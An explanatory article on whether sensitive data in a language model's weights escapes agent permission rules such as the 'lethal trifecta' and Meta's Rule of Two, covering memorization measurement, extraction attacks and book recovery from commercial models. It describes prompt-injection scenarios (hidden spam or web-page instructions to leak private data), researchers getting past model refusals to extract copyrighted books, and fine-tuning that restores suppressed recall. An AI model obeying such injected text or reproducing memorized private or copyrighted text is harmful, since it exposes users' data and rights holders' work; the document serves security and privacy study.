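# Sensitive knowledge in model weights and the limits of permission rules for AI systems

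## What do permission rules for AI agents assume about where sensitive information is kept?

Permission rules for AI agents limit what an AI system may read and do when it acts on someone's behalf. The best-known rules assume that sensitive information is kept in a mailbox, file or database, which an administrator can connect to the system or disconnect from it. But the language model that reads and writes text for the system also contains information from its training, which an administrator can't disconnect. How much this matters depends on what information people can extract from the model, and on whether developers can remove it or restrict access to it first.

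### Models, prompts and agents

A language model produces text one small piece at a time. Its weights, also called parameters, are numbers that determine which piece is likely to come next. A large model has many billions of them. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model.

Developers usually pretrain a model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it more briefly on chosen data. According to *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of how developers build agents, pretraining gives a model its broad knowledge of the world, and fine-tuning shapes how the model uses that knowledge. Fine-tuning can also add information, so if a company fine-tunes a model on its own contracts, the weights may retain some of the contracts' contents.

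The prompt is the text a model receives when it is used, which consists of the developer's instructions, the user's request and anything else the surrounding software adds. It has to fit into a space called the context window. Some of it may come from retrieval, in which software searches a document store for passages that match the question and pastes them into the prompt. The model can then answer from documents it was not trained on.

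An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a browser or an email account, to carry out a task. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) describes the basic design as a loop in which the model decides what to do next, does it, looks at the result and repeats until the task is finished. Many agents also have a memory, a store outside the model where the software keeps notes from one session to the next.

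Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term, traces this weakness to how models take in text. The user's instructions and the text of a web page reach the model as one sequence, and the model cannot reliably tell by their source which to obey. If a page says the user wants their private data emailed to a certain address, an agent asked to summarise the page may well send the data.

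### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In June 2025, Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of features in AI agents: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker who can get text in front of an agent with all three can have it fetch the data and send them off. An agent with access to email has nearly all three, since anyone can write to its owner. Willison's example is a message that asks the assistant to forward its owner's password-reset emails and then delete them. A connector for the code-hosting site GitHub also combined the three features, because it could read public issue reports that anyone can file, open private code repositories, and publish proposed changes. Willison had little faith in products that promise to filter out such attacks, and advised users to avoid the combination.

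Four months later Meta turned the idea into a design rule. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session, for as long as nobody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can have access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

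Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as by overwriting a file or making a booking. Adding this property makes the rule cover sabotage as well as theft. A person or some other reliable check must approve the actions of any agent that needs all three properties in a single session.

Meta illustrates the rule with a hypothetical assistant, Email-Bot, which reads incoming mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. A spam email contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox's private contents to the attacker. The attack needs all three properties in turn: the spam has to reach the model, the model has to access the inbox, and the model has to send the contents to the attacker. Each configuration the rule permits blocks a different one of these steps.

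In the [BC] version, Email-Bot processes mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, so the spam never enters the context window. In the [AB] version, it reads all mail but can send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. In the [AC] version, it reads spam and sends mail freely but has no access to sensitive data or systems. Meta's example of this version is a bot running in a test environment, where Meta says an injection that reaches the agent will have "no meaningful impact".

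A more natural [AC] agent is Meta's web research assistant, which has to read arbitrary pages and fill in forms on them. Its designers would run the browser in a sandbox, isolated from other systems and without data from any logged-in session. They would also limit the agent's access to private information "beyond the initial prompt".

Meta's first diagram marked the overlap of any two properties as "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, liked the rule but objected to that label, because an agent that takes untrusted input and can change things can do harm even if there is no private data to steal. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers access to every sensitive system, so an agent without [B] can act freely, but only where nothing important is at stake. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

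Developers still build on this logic. In 2026 posts collected as Willison (2026), *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Willison welcomed OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests, because it directly targets the third part of the trifecta, the ability to send data out. Resistance to injection has also improved. A firm commissioned by Anthropic made 720 injection attempts on three Claude models in the coding agent Claude Code, and none succeeded. The agent was running in a mode where software reviews risky actions in place of the user. Willison wanted more independent confirmation before relying on this resistance, and kept looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

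### Private data at the end of a connection

In both texts, private data is something an agent retrieves. Willison calls access to it "one of the most common purposes of tools in the first place". The caption to [B] in Meta's diagram lists private user data, company secrets, production settings and source code, all of which are normally kept in systems that require a login. Every control Meta proposes for removing [B] acts on a connection, by leaving out the inbox, clearing session data from the browser, or keeping the agent away from production systems. The one exception is the brief mention of the initial prompt, where a user may type something private.

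This is a reasonable way to think about the attacks both authors were considering, which stole emails, files and customer records from live systems. The wording of [B] also allows a wider reading, since "access to private data" could cover data inside the model. But neither text tells developers to ask what data the model was trained on.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on its customer correspondence and deploys it as a web research assistant in the [AC] configuration. The browser runs in a sandbox, and the agent has no mailbox or customer database. A page it visits could still contain an instruction to write down whatever the model can produce about a named customer and submit it through a form. If the weights contain that information, the model has property [B] even with every tool disconnected, so the deployed agent has all three properties, [A], [B] and [C]. Starting a new session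 doesn't help, because that clears the prompt but doesn't change the weights. The attack defeats the rule only if it produces true and useful information, which depends on how much models retain and how easily it can be extracted.

### Four places where information can sit

Research on agents has mostly been separate from research on what models store. Lahjouji and Colaco list six places where an agent handles data: databases, files, document collections prepared for retrieval, tools, agent memory, and messages between agents. The list does not include the model's weights, and their survey covers work on what standalone models memorize from training data only where it bears on one of the six.

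*Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes the weights among the places information can be kept, along with the current context, external stores and records of past interactions. Its test for information in the weights is to turn off retrieval and tools, clear anything cached from earlier sessions, and question the model. Whatever the model can still reliably produce comes from the weights. The four places differ in three practical powers they give an administrator.

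| Place | Can someone list what is there? | Can someone restrict who gets it? | Can someone delete one item? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Yes, the software can log the full text | Partly: software controls what goes in, but the model may leak it | Yes, it normally lasts only for the session |
| Document store | Yes | Yes, down to a single document or table row | Yes, if index entries and copies go too |
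| Agent memory | Partly: the list that users see can be incomplete | Partly: entries can resurface for another user or task | Partly: summaries can outlive the original |
| Weights | No | Not item by item: all users normally query the same weights | Not reliably |

The prompt is the easiest place to inspect, and it holds information for the shortest time. Models keep intermediate results from the text they have just processed. These usually last only for the current or cached session unless the software saves them elsewhere, according to *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory techniques. But telling a model not to reveal a private fact in the prompt is weak protection. In the experiments in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), models correctly refused to reveal a protected value but still leaked it, because the value changed the statistical pattern of their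 other output. The tests covered only digits and yes-or-no attributes, and the attacker had to study the particular model beforehand.

Permission rules work best for information kept in a document store. Databases have long had controls on who may read which row, column or document. Even here, deleting the original file is not enough. Retrieval systems also represent each passage by an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and Lahjouji and Colaco note that attackers can turn embeddings back into text. A retrieved passage also becomes part of the prompt and shares the prompt's weaknesses.

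Agent memory looks like a document store but has proved harder to manage. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) gave five commercial agents (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika) information about invented people, covering 83 personal attributes. They then compared the memory list that each product shows its users with what the agent revealed when asked directly about single attributes. On average, direct questions revealed 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the list did. The gap was 31 points for ChatGPT and zero for Claude.

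After the researchers deleted everything, all five agents still leaked some of it. For details mentioned in ordinary conversation, the leakage rate under direct questions was 26.7% for ChatGPT, 0.6% for Claude and zero for Gemini, though Gemini leaked a little under less direct prompts. The companies do not publish how their agents' memory works, so the audit cannot show where the leaked information was stored.

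Deleted information likely survives in part because systems keep copies derived from it, such as summaries. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, built their own memory system, planted made-up codes in chat histories, and had the system store summaries alongside the raw text. When they deleted only the raw text, the code remained recoverable from a summary in about 20% of cases, no better than if they had deleted nothing. Every method that also cleaned the summaries reduced this to zero. The deletion test used only 50 histories, and exact codes are easier to trace than a fact that a summary has paraphrased. Still, engineers could find the cause of the failure and fix it because the store could be inspected.

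Nobody can point to where a model's weights store a particular fact. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), another survey, illustrates the problem with the question "where exactly in the weights is the user's birthday stored?" The weights have no entry to look up, no record of which document a fact came from, and no access control list, which specifies the people and groups allowed to read a document. Zhang and colleagues call information in the weights "persistent and hard to revoke". Draft guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which Jarin and colleagues quote, warns that erasing personal data may be impossible without retraining or deleting the model.

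Most deployed agents therefore keep what they learn about their users in stores that people can inspect. That choice does not affect information already in the weights from pretraining and fine-tuning.

### Secrets and hazardous knowledge

Model weights can contain two kinds of sensitive content. The first is a secret, which is a specific fact or string that does harm if the wrong person learns it. For example, an access key is a string of characters that a program uses to prove it may use a service. Because the key's owner may use it freely but a stranger may not, the natural remedy is to control who receives it. The owner can also cancel the key, which makes any copy in a model's weights useless, but there is no equivalent for secrets such as a person's salary or diagnosis.

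Hazardous knowledge is general know-how that could help someone cause serious harm, such as how to make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily. It is often public in scattered pieces, it has no owner who could cancel it, and a vaccine researcher may have a legitimate use for it. Removing one document from the training data may achieve little if many others contain the same information.

The trifecta and the Rule of Two also address a different attacker, an outsider who turns an agent against its own user. With hazardous knowledge, the attacker may be the user, who can ask for it directly instead of hiding instructions in a web page, or try to talk the model out of refusing. Willison calls this jailbreaking, gives a napalm recipe as the typical goal, and treats it as a separate issue from prompt injection. Meta likewise lists "attacker uplift", which usually means the help a model gives to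 somebody who intends harm, first among the threats that the Rule of Two does not sufficiently protect against.

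## How do a model's weights come to hold particular texts, and how is that measured?

Training leaves some of the training data in a model's weights, occasionally word for word, even though developers don't ask for this. Researchers call this memorization. Extraction means getting the model to output memorized training data, word for word or nearly so. A model can memorize a text that nobody manages to extract, so a failed extraction doesn't prove that the text wasn't memorized.

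### How training stores a text

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. During training, software takes a passage and checks, at each position, what probability the model gave to the token that comes next. The loss is a number that is higher when that probability is lower. A procedure called gradient descent calculates how the average loss over a batch of passages would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers that average. It then repeats the process with the next batch.

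Training does not separate general patterns from the details of one document. Suppose a passage contains the words "My phone number is" and then seven digits. The loss falls if the weights shift toward predicting ordinary English grammar or toward predicting those seven digits after those words. Thousands of other passages also shift the weights toward the grammar, but only copies of this one shift them toward the digits, and training on other text can wear that effect away. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) tracked this with a number they had planted in the training data. The number's effect on the model's probabilities jumped after each batch that contained it, then faded over the batches that didn't.

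In another experiment, they added one sentence with a social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the result. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the model supplied the rest. It had about 600,000 parameters, far too few to store the news articles whole. They also had not trained it for too long, since they stopped when it did best on text it had not seen.

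Because of how training works, a memorized text is not stored in a file that someone could delete. Each training step changes weights that the model also uses for other text, and later steps change them again. A memorized phone number exists only as the combined effect of many small changes that make one continuation likely. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that models do not contain bit-for-bit copies of their training data. They define a text as memorized if a suitable prompt can make the model generate a very close copy.

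### Why rare cases get stored

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) showed that learning only general patterns and ignoring everything that occurs only once can reduce a model's accuracy. The argument concerns models that assign labels, such as the name of the animal in a photograph. The category "bird" covers many smaller groups, such as one species seen from below. A few of these groups are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail.

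In a dataset of n examples, some groups will appear exactly once. Some of these groups make up roughly one in n of all cases, so a model that learns the label of the single example will do better on later cases of the same kind. Others are outliers that will almost never come up again. Nobody can tell the two kinds apart from one example, so a learning method that skips the outliers will also skip some useful examples, which in long-tailed data together represent a significant share of later cases. In Feldman's numerical example, with 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one from their group. A method that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate, which is around 15% when there are ten labels.

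Feldman measures memorization of an example by taking the probability that a model labels it correctly after training on the full dataset, and subtracting the probability that it does so after training on the same data without that example. A large difference means that the model could not have predicted the label from the other data.

Feldman explains why training methods that work well tend to fit one-off examples, including useless ones. The theorem is about labels, though, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that it's unclear how far such results carry over to more typical datasets. The theorem also doesn't show that a good language model has to contain anyone's access key. A random key doesn't help predict anything else, and software can often recognize one by its format and remove it before training.

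### The fifty-token test

The standard test for extraction needs a sample of the training data. The tester takes a 100-token passage, gives the model the first 50 tokens as a prompt, and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes these lengths as common in the field. Fifty tokens are about 25 words of English, more than a typical sentence. The basic version of the test uses greedy decoding, meaning the model always outputs the most likely next token.

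Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, used this test to find out what makes extraction more likely. They worked mainly with GPT-Neo, a family of open models with up to 6 billion parameters, whose training data is public. Three factors mattered:

- **Model size.** A model ten times larger reproduced an additional 19 percentage points of the test passages.
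- **Repetition.** Models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the training data. The rate climbed steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies, up to the 900 or so that the test covered.
- **Length of context.** The largest model reproduced 33% of the passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token one.

They had deliberately filled the sample with repeated passages, so these percentages are much higher than for ordinary training text. For the training data as a whole, they estimated at least 1% for the 6-billion-parameter model.

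A larger model might complete more passages because it is better at guessing, rather than because it has memorized more. To check, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, an older family of models trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Most of GPT-Neo's completions therefore came from memorization.

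### Many tries at the same text

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, so it gives the same output every time. Commercial products usually choose at random among the likelier tokens, so repeating a prompt can produce different answers. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, greedy decoding matched the first 36 tokens of a passage and then went wrong because the correct next token was only the second most likely. Random sampling produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time, so an attacker would need about six tries on average.

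If one try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a probability p = 0.1% of producing a passage on each try, the chance that it produces the passage at least once in n = 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Around 3,000 tries would raise it to 95%. Testers can find p by running the true passage through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, without generating thousands of texts.

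Hayes and colleagues call a passage extractable if n tries would produce it with at least a chosen probability. How strict the threshold should be depends on what is at stake. Someone looking for a card number may need only one success in thousands of tries, since they can check whether the card works. On 10,000 emails in the training data of Pythia 2.8B, another open model, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% and unlimited sampling up to 9.04%. By the same measure, limits on use offer some protection. The rate is close to zero if the tester allows fewer than ten tries and requires near-certain success.

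Diffusion language models, a newer type, fill in blanked-out tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the formula to these models. In matched tests, they leaked less personal information than conventional models, but exact recovery became more likely when they filled in the blanks in smaller steps.

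### Telling memorization from good guessing

A model can also complete a training passage correctly because the passage is predictable. In an extreme case, a tester could paste in a paragraph and ask the model to repeat it, which would work equally well for a paragraph written that morning. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue that every claim that a model has memorized a text needs a comparison with similar text that can't have been in its training data. The tester runs the same procedure on both, and counts a training passage as memorized only if the model is more likely to produce it than predictability can explain.

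The test used OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, and 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. When the model had to supply ten tokens, it got 7.54% of the older passages and 1.84% of the newer ones right, so guessing would account for about 24% of the apparent extraction. With 50 tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only success among the newer passages was text that turned out to be in the training data.

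Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, are more sceptical about extraction as evidence. They trained small models on web text after carefully removing all duplicates. Once the dataset was large enough, the models reproduced training passages no more often than unseen ones, so every successful extraction came from general skill at prediction. Cooper and colleagues reply that researchers doing this kind of work overlook near-copies of training text among the supposedly unseen passages, and that the failure of one procedure doesn't discredit extraction in general. The disagreement has limited practical importance because large collections of web text usually contain repeats, and models reproduce repeated passages most.

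### Planted secrets

Many secrets are much shorter than 50 tokens. To measure how strongly a model memorizes a short secret, researchers plant a made-up one, called a canary, in the training data. They pick it at random from a known set, so they know the exact probability of guessing it by chance.

Carlini and colleagues introduced the measure for this in 2018. After training, the tester ranks every possible secret by the probability the model gives it, and calculates

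exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers. If the planted number ranks first, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 29.9 bits, which is the maximum. If it ranks thousandth, its exposure is about 19.9 bits. If it ranks halfway down the list, as it might by chance alone, its exposure is 1 bit.

Exposure measures how highly a model ranks a secret among the possible alternatives, not how likely the model is to output it. In one of the 2018 tests, the planted number, 281265017, ranked first of a billion, and the model gave it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up. Yet greedy decoding, which picks the most likely digit at each step, would have missed it because the most likely first digit was 0. An attacker with a list of candidates, or with the first few digits, would still have found it.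 Google used the same method to test Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on the messages of millions of users. Even a phrase planted 10,000 times among a billion sequences reached an exposure of only 10, too low for the researchers' extraction methods to find it.

*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), recent work from OpenAI, shows that such results can depend heavily on whether the text a model is trained to produce also appears in its input. The researchers fine-tuned an open 20-billion-parameter model to classify bank customers' queries, and planted four-digit codes, for which the maximum exposure is 13.3, in the training data. Each training example paired an input with a reply, and only the reply counted toward the loss. When the code appeared in both, median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 repetitions.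 When the researchers blanked out the code in the input, median exposure reached the maximum by 16 repetitions. The model could learn to copy the code from the input in the first case, but in the second it could predict the code only by storing a link between that code and that customer.

This suggests that when a company fine-tunes a model on its customer correspondence, replies containing an account number that an employee looked up are riskier than replies repeating one the customer had just given.

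How often a text is repeated in training is also a poor guide to safety. Planted codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when all the planted codes did, and 13.3 when others appeared more often. Codes that appeared eight times scored 3.7 if they came early in training and 13.3 if they came late, but the early codes scored higher when the size of the training steps shrank over time. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that a low result under one design is not enough evidence of low risk under another.

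### How much a model can hold

Morris and colleagues also estimated how much a model can memorize in total. They trained GPT-style models from scratch on sequences of random tokens. Random data contains no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by storing it. A dataset of N sequences, each with S tokens from a vocabulary of V, contains N × S × log₂V bits of information. To measure how much of this a model had memorized, they subtracted the number of bits needed to encode the same data using the trained model's probabilities. As they enlarged the dataset, the memorized amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

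At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters would hold 25.2 billion bits, or about 3.15 gigabytes. This is a large extrapolation, since the models in the experiment had at most 20 million parameters. The estimate also varies with the method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the 3.6-bit figure with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, which came from made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 bits per parameter using random labels. At those rates, the 7-billion-parameter model would hold about 1.75 or 0.7 gigabytes.

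Storing each weight more precisely adds little capacity. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision from 16 to 32 bits per weight, average capacity rose from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

All these figures are totals for the entire training data. One recent model with 8 billion parameters learned from 15 trillion tokens, so at 3.6 bits per parameter it has room for about one five-hundredth of a bit per token. It cannot have stored more than a small part of its training text word for word. But models don't divide their capacity evenly, and a secret takes up very little of it. A random nine-digit number needs about 30 bits, so 3.15 gigabytes would in principle have room for more than 800 million of them. A model's total capacity therefore doesn't show whether it has stored a particular secret.

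### Was this item in the training data?

Membership inference tests whether a given item was in the training data, whereas extraction has to produce the item itself. In the simplest version of membership inference, the tester measures the model's loss on the item and answers yes if the loss is below a cutoff. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a clinic trained a model on its cancer patients' records, knowing that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

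Membership inference, which tests whether a text was in the training data, can succeed even when the text can't be extracted. In some experiments by Morris and colleagues, it scored 0.97, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, although the tester could extract nothing. The score fell toward 0.5 as the training data grew. The researchers predict that this method will do no better than chance on the average item in a modern model's training data.

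Some reports of better results are unreliable. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) describes benchmarks in which the training texts and the comparison texts came from different periods, so a simple program could tell them apart by which words occurred, without using the model at all. The paper's own tests used membership inference to pick the true ending of a passage from 20 candidates that a model had generated. Most methods did about as well as choosing the ending with the highest probability, and a few did slightly better.

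### What a failed extraction shows

A failed extraction attempt shows only that one prompt and one sampling method did not produce the text in a certain number of tries. Suppose each try has a 0.01% chance of producing the text. A tester who makes 1,000 tries will fail to extract it about 90% of the time, while an attacker who makes 100,000 is almost certain to succeed. A different prompt can also change the chance of success per try, as the jump from 33% to 65% with longer prompts showed.

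A model can also contain information that it almost never states. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, roughly 1,700 factual questions, such as who made a certain product or wrote a certain book. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it had not come up. They ranked the answers once by probabilities that anyone querying the model could observe, and once with a simple classifier, trained on different questions, whose input was the numbers the model computes internally while processing an answer.

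The classifier ranked correct answers above wrong ones more reliably than the best outside method did, by a relative 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma and 14% for Meta's Llama. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 samples, yet the classifier ranked that answer above every wrong one. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma strongly favoured BMW, which makes an engine called the B58. It never produced "Volvo Buses", but the classifier ranked that answer first.

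These were public facts, and the models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to private data or larger models. The method also requires access to the model's internals and a list of candidates that includes the right answer. Someone who has downloaded a model and wants to know which of a few diagnoses belongs to a named person might meet both conditions, but a stranger who can only send prompts to a company's agent would not have access to the model's internals.

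Some memorized text is practically impossible for that stranger to extract. Cooper and colleagues found passages whose probability was far too high for guesswork but still only about 10⁻²¹. At a thousand tries per second, a 95% chance of producing one would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. They therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes the comparison with unseen text and that a realistic number of tries would almost certainly produce.

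## How much stored text has been recovered from commercial models?

The tests described so far mostly used open models whose training data is public. Companies that sell access to a model rarely publish its training data. They also train the model to answer like an assistant rather than continue a given passage, so the fifty-token test usually fails on it.

In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues got past both obstacles with an early ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. They used prompts unrelated to the text they recovered (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, *Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They couldn't check the output against OpenAI's training data, so they looked for exact matches of at least 50 tokens in a collection of text that developers were likely to have used. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters, or roughly 700 words.

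That experiment showed that a commercial product could output its training data, but the researchers had little control over which text it produced. The extracted text may also be trivial. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, mention that researchers extracted an alphabetical list of US states from ChatGPT, but such a list doesn't show that the model memorized any particular author's work.

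### Books as a test

Testers can use a book to test how much of a chosen text a model contains, by comparing the output with the original word by word and calculating the share recovered. A book is also long enough to rule out luck, since nobody could reproduce a thousand words of a novel by guessing.

Cooper and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models on 50 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta has said it used to train its first Llama models. They used Hayes and colleagues' method to calculate how likely a model was to reproduce a given 50-token stretch of a book exactly in one try.

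Most models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part, but a few books were clear exceptions. The table compares the first Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, who has sued Meta over its use of books. It shows the share of each book that falls in passages the model had at least a 50% or at least a 1% chance of reproducing per try.

| Model | Harry Potter, 50% chance | Harry Potter, 1% chance | *Sandman Slim*, 50% chance | *Sandman Slim*, 1% chance |
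|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.26% | 90.89% | 0.12% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 4.40% | 25.48% | 0.10% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.08% | 0.40% | 0.26% | 0.34% |

Llama 1 was trained on both novels, since both are in Books3, but much of the text was extractable for only one of them. An average over many books would hide this difference. It would be low for every model in the study, including Llama 3.1 70B, which had also memorized *1984* and *The Great Gatsby* almost entirely.

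Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the first line of the first Harry Potter book and generated a nearly exact copy of the whole text. They used beam search, a method that extends several candidate continuations at once and keeps the most probable ones. Beam search needs the model's probabilities, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see. Customers of a commercial service usually can't, and they also face any safeguards the company has added.

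### Four commercial models

Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested whether books can be recovered under those conditions. They tried to extract thirteen books, eleven of them under US copyright, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They gave each model only a few words from the start of a book, asked it to continue the text exactly, and then kept asking for more. Gemini and Grok complied with the first request. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, but the researchers overcame the refusals.

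To score the result, they wrote software that finds runs of words appearing in the same order in the book and in the output. The software joins runs separated by only a word or two and discards any that are still shorter than 20 words. It then joins what is left across gaps of up to ten words and discards everything shorter than 100 words. The score, which they call near-verbatim recall, is

near-verbatim recall = matching words that remain ÷ words in the book

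The words in the gaps don't count as matches, and neither does text that the model produced out of order, so the score tends to be too low. These are the results for the first Harry Potter book:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
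| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Claude also produced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and none of the models could continue even its opening.

GPT-4.1's score is low partly because the model refused to continue after the end of the first chapter. The researchers recovered more text in a more intensive version of the experiment, which started afresh from the first sentence of each chapter. The 4.0%, about 3,200 words, is therefore a minimum for what the weights contain.

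Harry Potter was an extreme case. Most of the experiments on the eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, although the researchers had mainly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized. All four models failed at the first step with *The Duchess War*, a novel from 2012. A small percentage of a long book can still be a lot of text. Grok produced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, or about 3,700 words.

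The figures aren't a ranking of the four companies, because most come from a single run and the researchers tuned the settings separately for each model to extract the most text. The tested models date from 2025, and the companies have since released newer ones. The researchers reported their findings to the companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. At the end of that period, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

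### Recall that came back after fine-tuning

A model that refuses to recite a book may have lost the text, or it may still contain the text but have learned not to output it. The difference matters to anyone deciding who may use the model, because a user who gets past the refusal could extract text that is still stored.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of the second possibility. They cut books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had a model summarize the plot of each. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn such summaries back into the original text, a task close to what a commercial writing assistant does. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned the models only on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested them on 51 books by 32 other authors, using prompts that contained summaries but no passages from the books.

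Their score was looser than near-verbatim recall. They sampled 100 outputs for each excerpt and counted a word as recovered if any output contained it in a run of at least five words that matched the book. Phrases that already appeared in the prompt didn't count.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4% across the study's 81 books and never matched more than 26 words in a row. After the Murakami training, the three models averaged 48.5% on the other authors' books, and the best results were between 85% and 90%. The longest single matches exceeded 460 words.

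Short matches make up most of that average. About 77% of the recovered words were in runs of five to nine words, and under 6% were in runs of 50 or more, so much less than half of a book with a score of 48.5% is readable as continuous text. However, the models produced long stretches of a few books. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words.

Learning to write like a novelist doesn't explain how the models reproduced hundreds of consecutive words from books that weren't in the fine-tuning data. The researchers also compared different fine-tuning material, using *The Handmaid's Tale* as the test book. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and almost certainly in the models' pretraining data, worked about as well as Murakami's. Machine-written stories in the same format had almost no effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning a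 model on text from its pretraining data restores access to other text in that data.

The clearest evidence comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta publishes its weights before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. The earlier version scored up to 92% on the test books, while the assistant version scored between 10.5% and 24.5%. After fine-tuning on Murakami, the assistant version scored between 49.7% and 80.3%.

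The Murakami novels didn't contain the test books, so the recovered text must already have been in the weights. Assistant training had suppressed it without removing it. Recall returned only partially, and the experiment doesn't show whether the missing text was erased or was still in the weights but not recovered.

The researchers didn't need the weights of GPT-4o or Gemini because OpenAI and Google offered fine-tuning as a service. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model therefore gives them access that ordinary users lack. Testing the standard version with prompts may be a poor way to predict what a customer's fine-tuned version will output.

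### Does the model contain a copy?

Developers have denied that their models contain any of this text. In comments to the US Copyright Office in 2023, which Liu and colleagues quote, OpenAI wrote that "the models do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google wrote that "there is no copy of the training data" in the model.

The statements are right about the format, but when a model can reproduce a whole novel from its first line, its weights function as a stored copy. Cooper and colleagues think both sides in the copyright lawsuits oversimplify. Authors describe models as copying machines, and companies say they contain only statistical patterns in language, but some books can be recovered almost whole while most can barely be recovered.

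GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers, songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court held that memorizing the lyrics in the model and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers both infringed copyright, as reported in RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI*.

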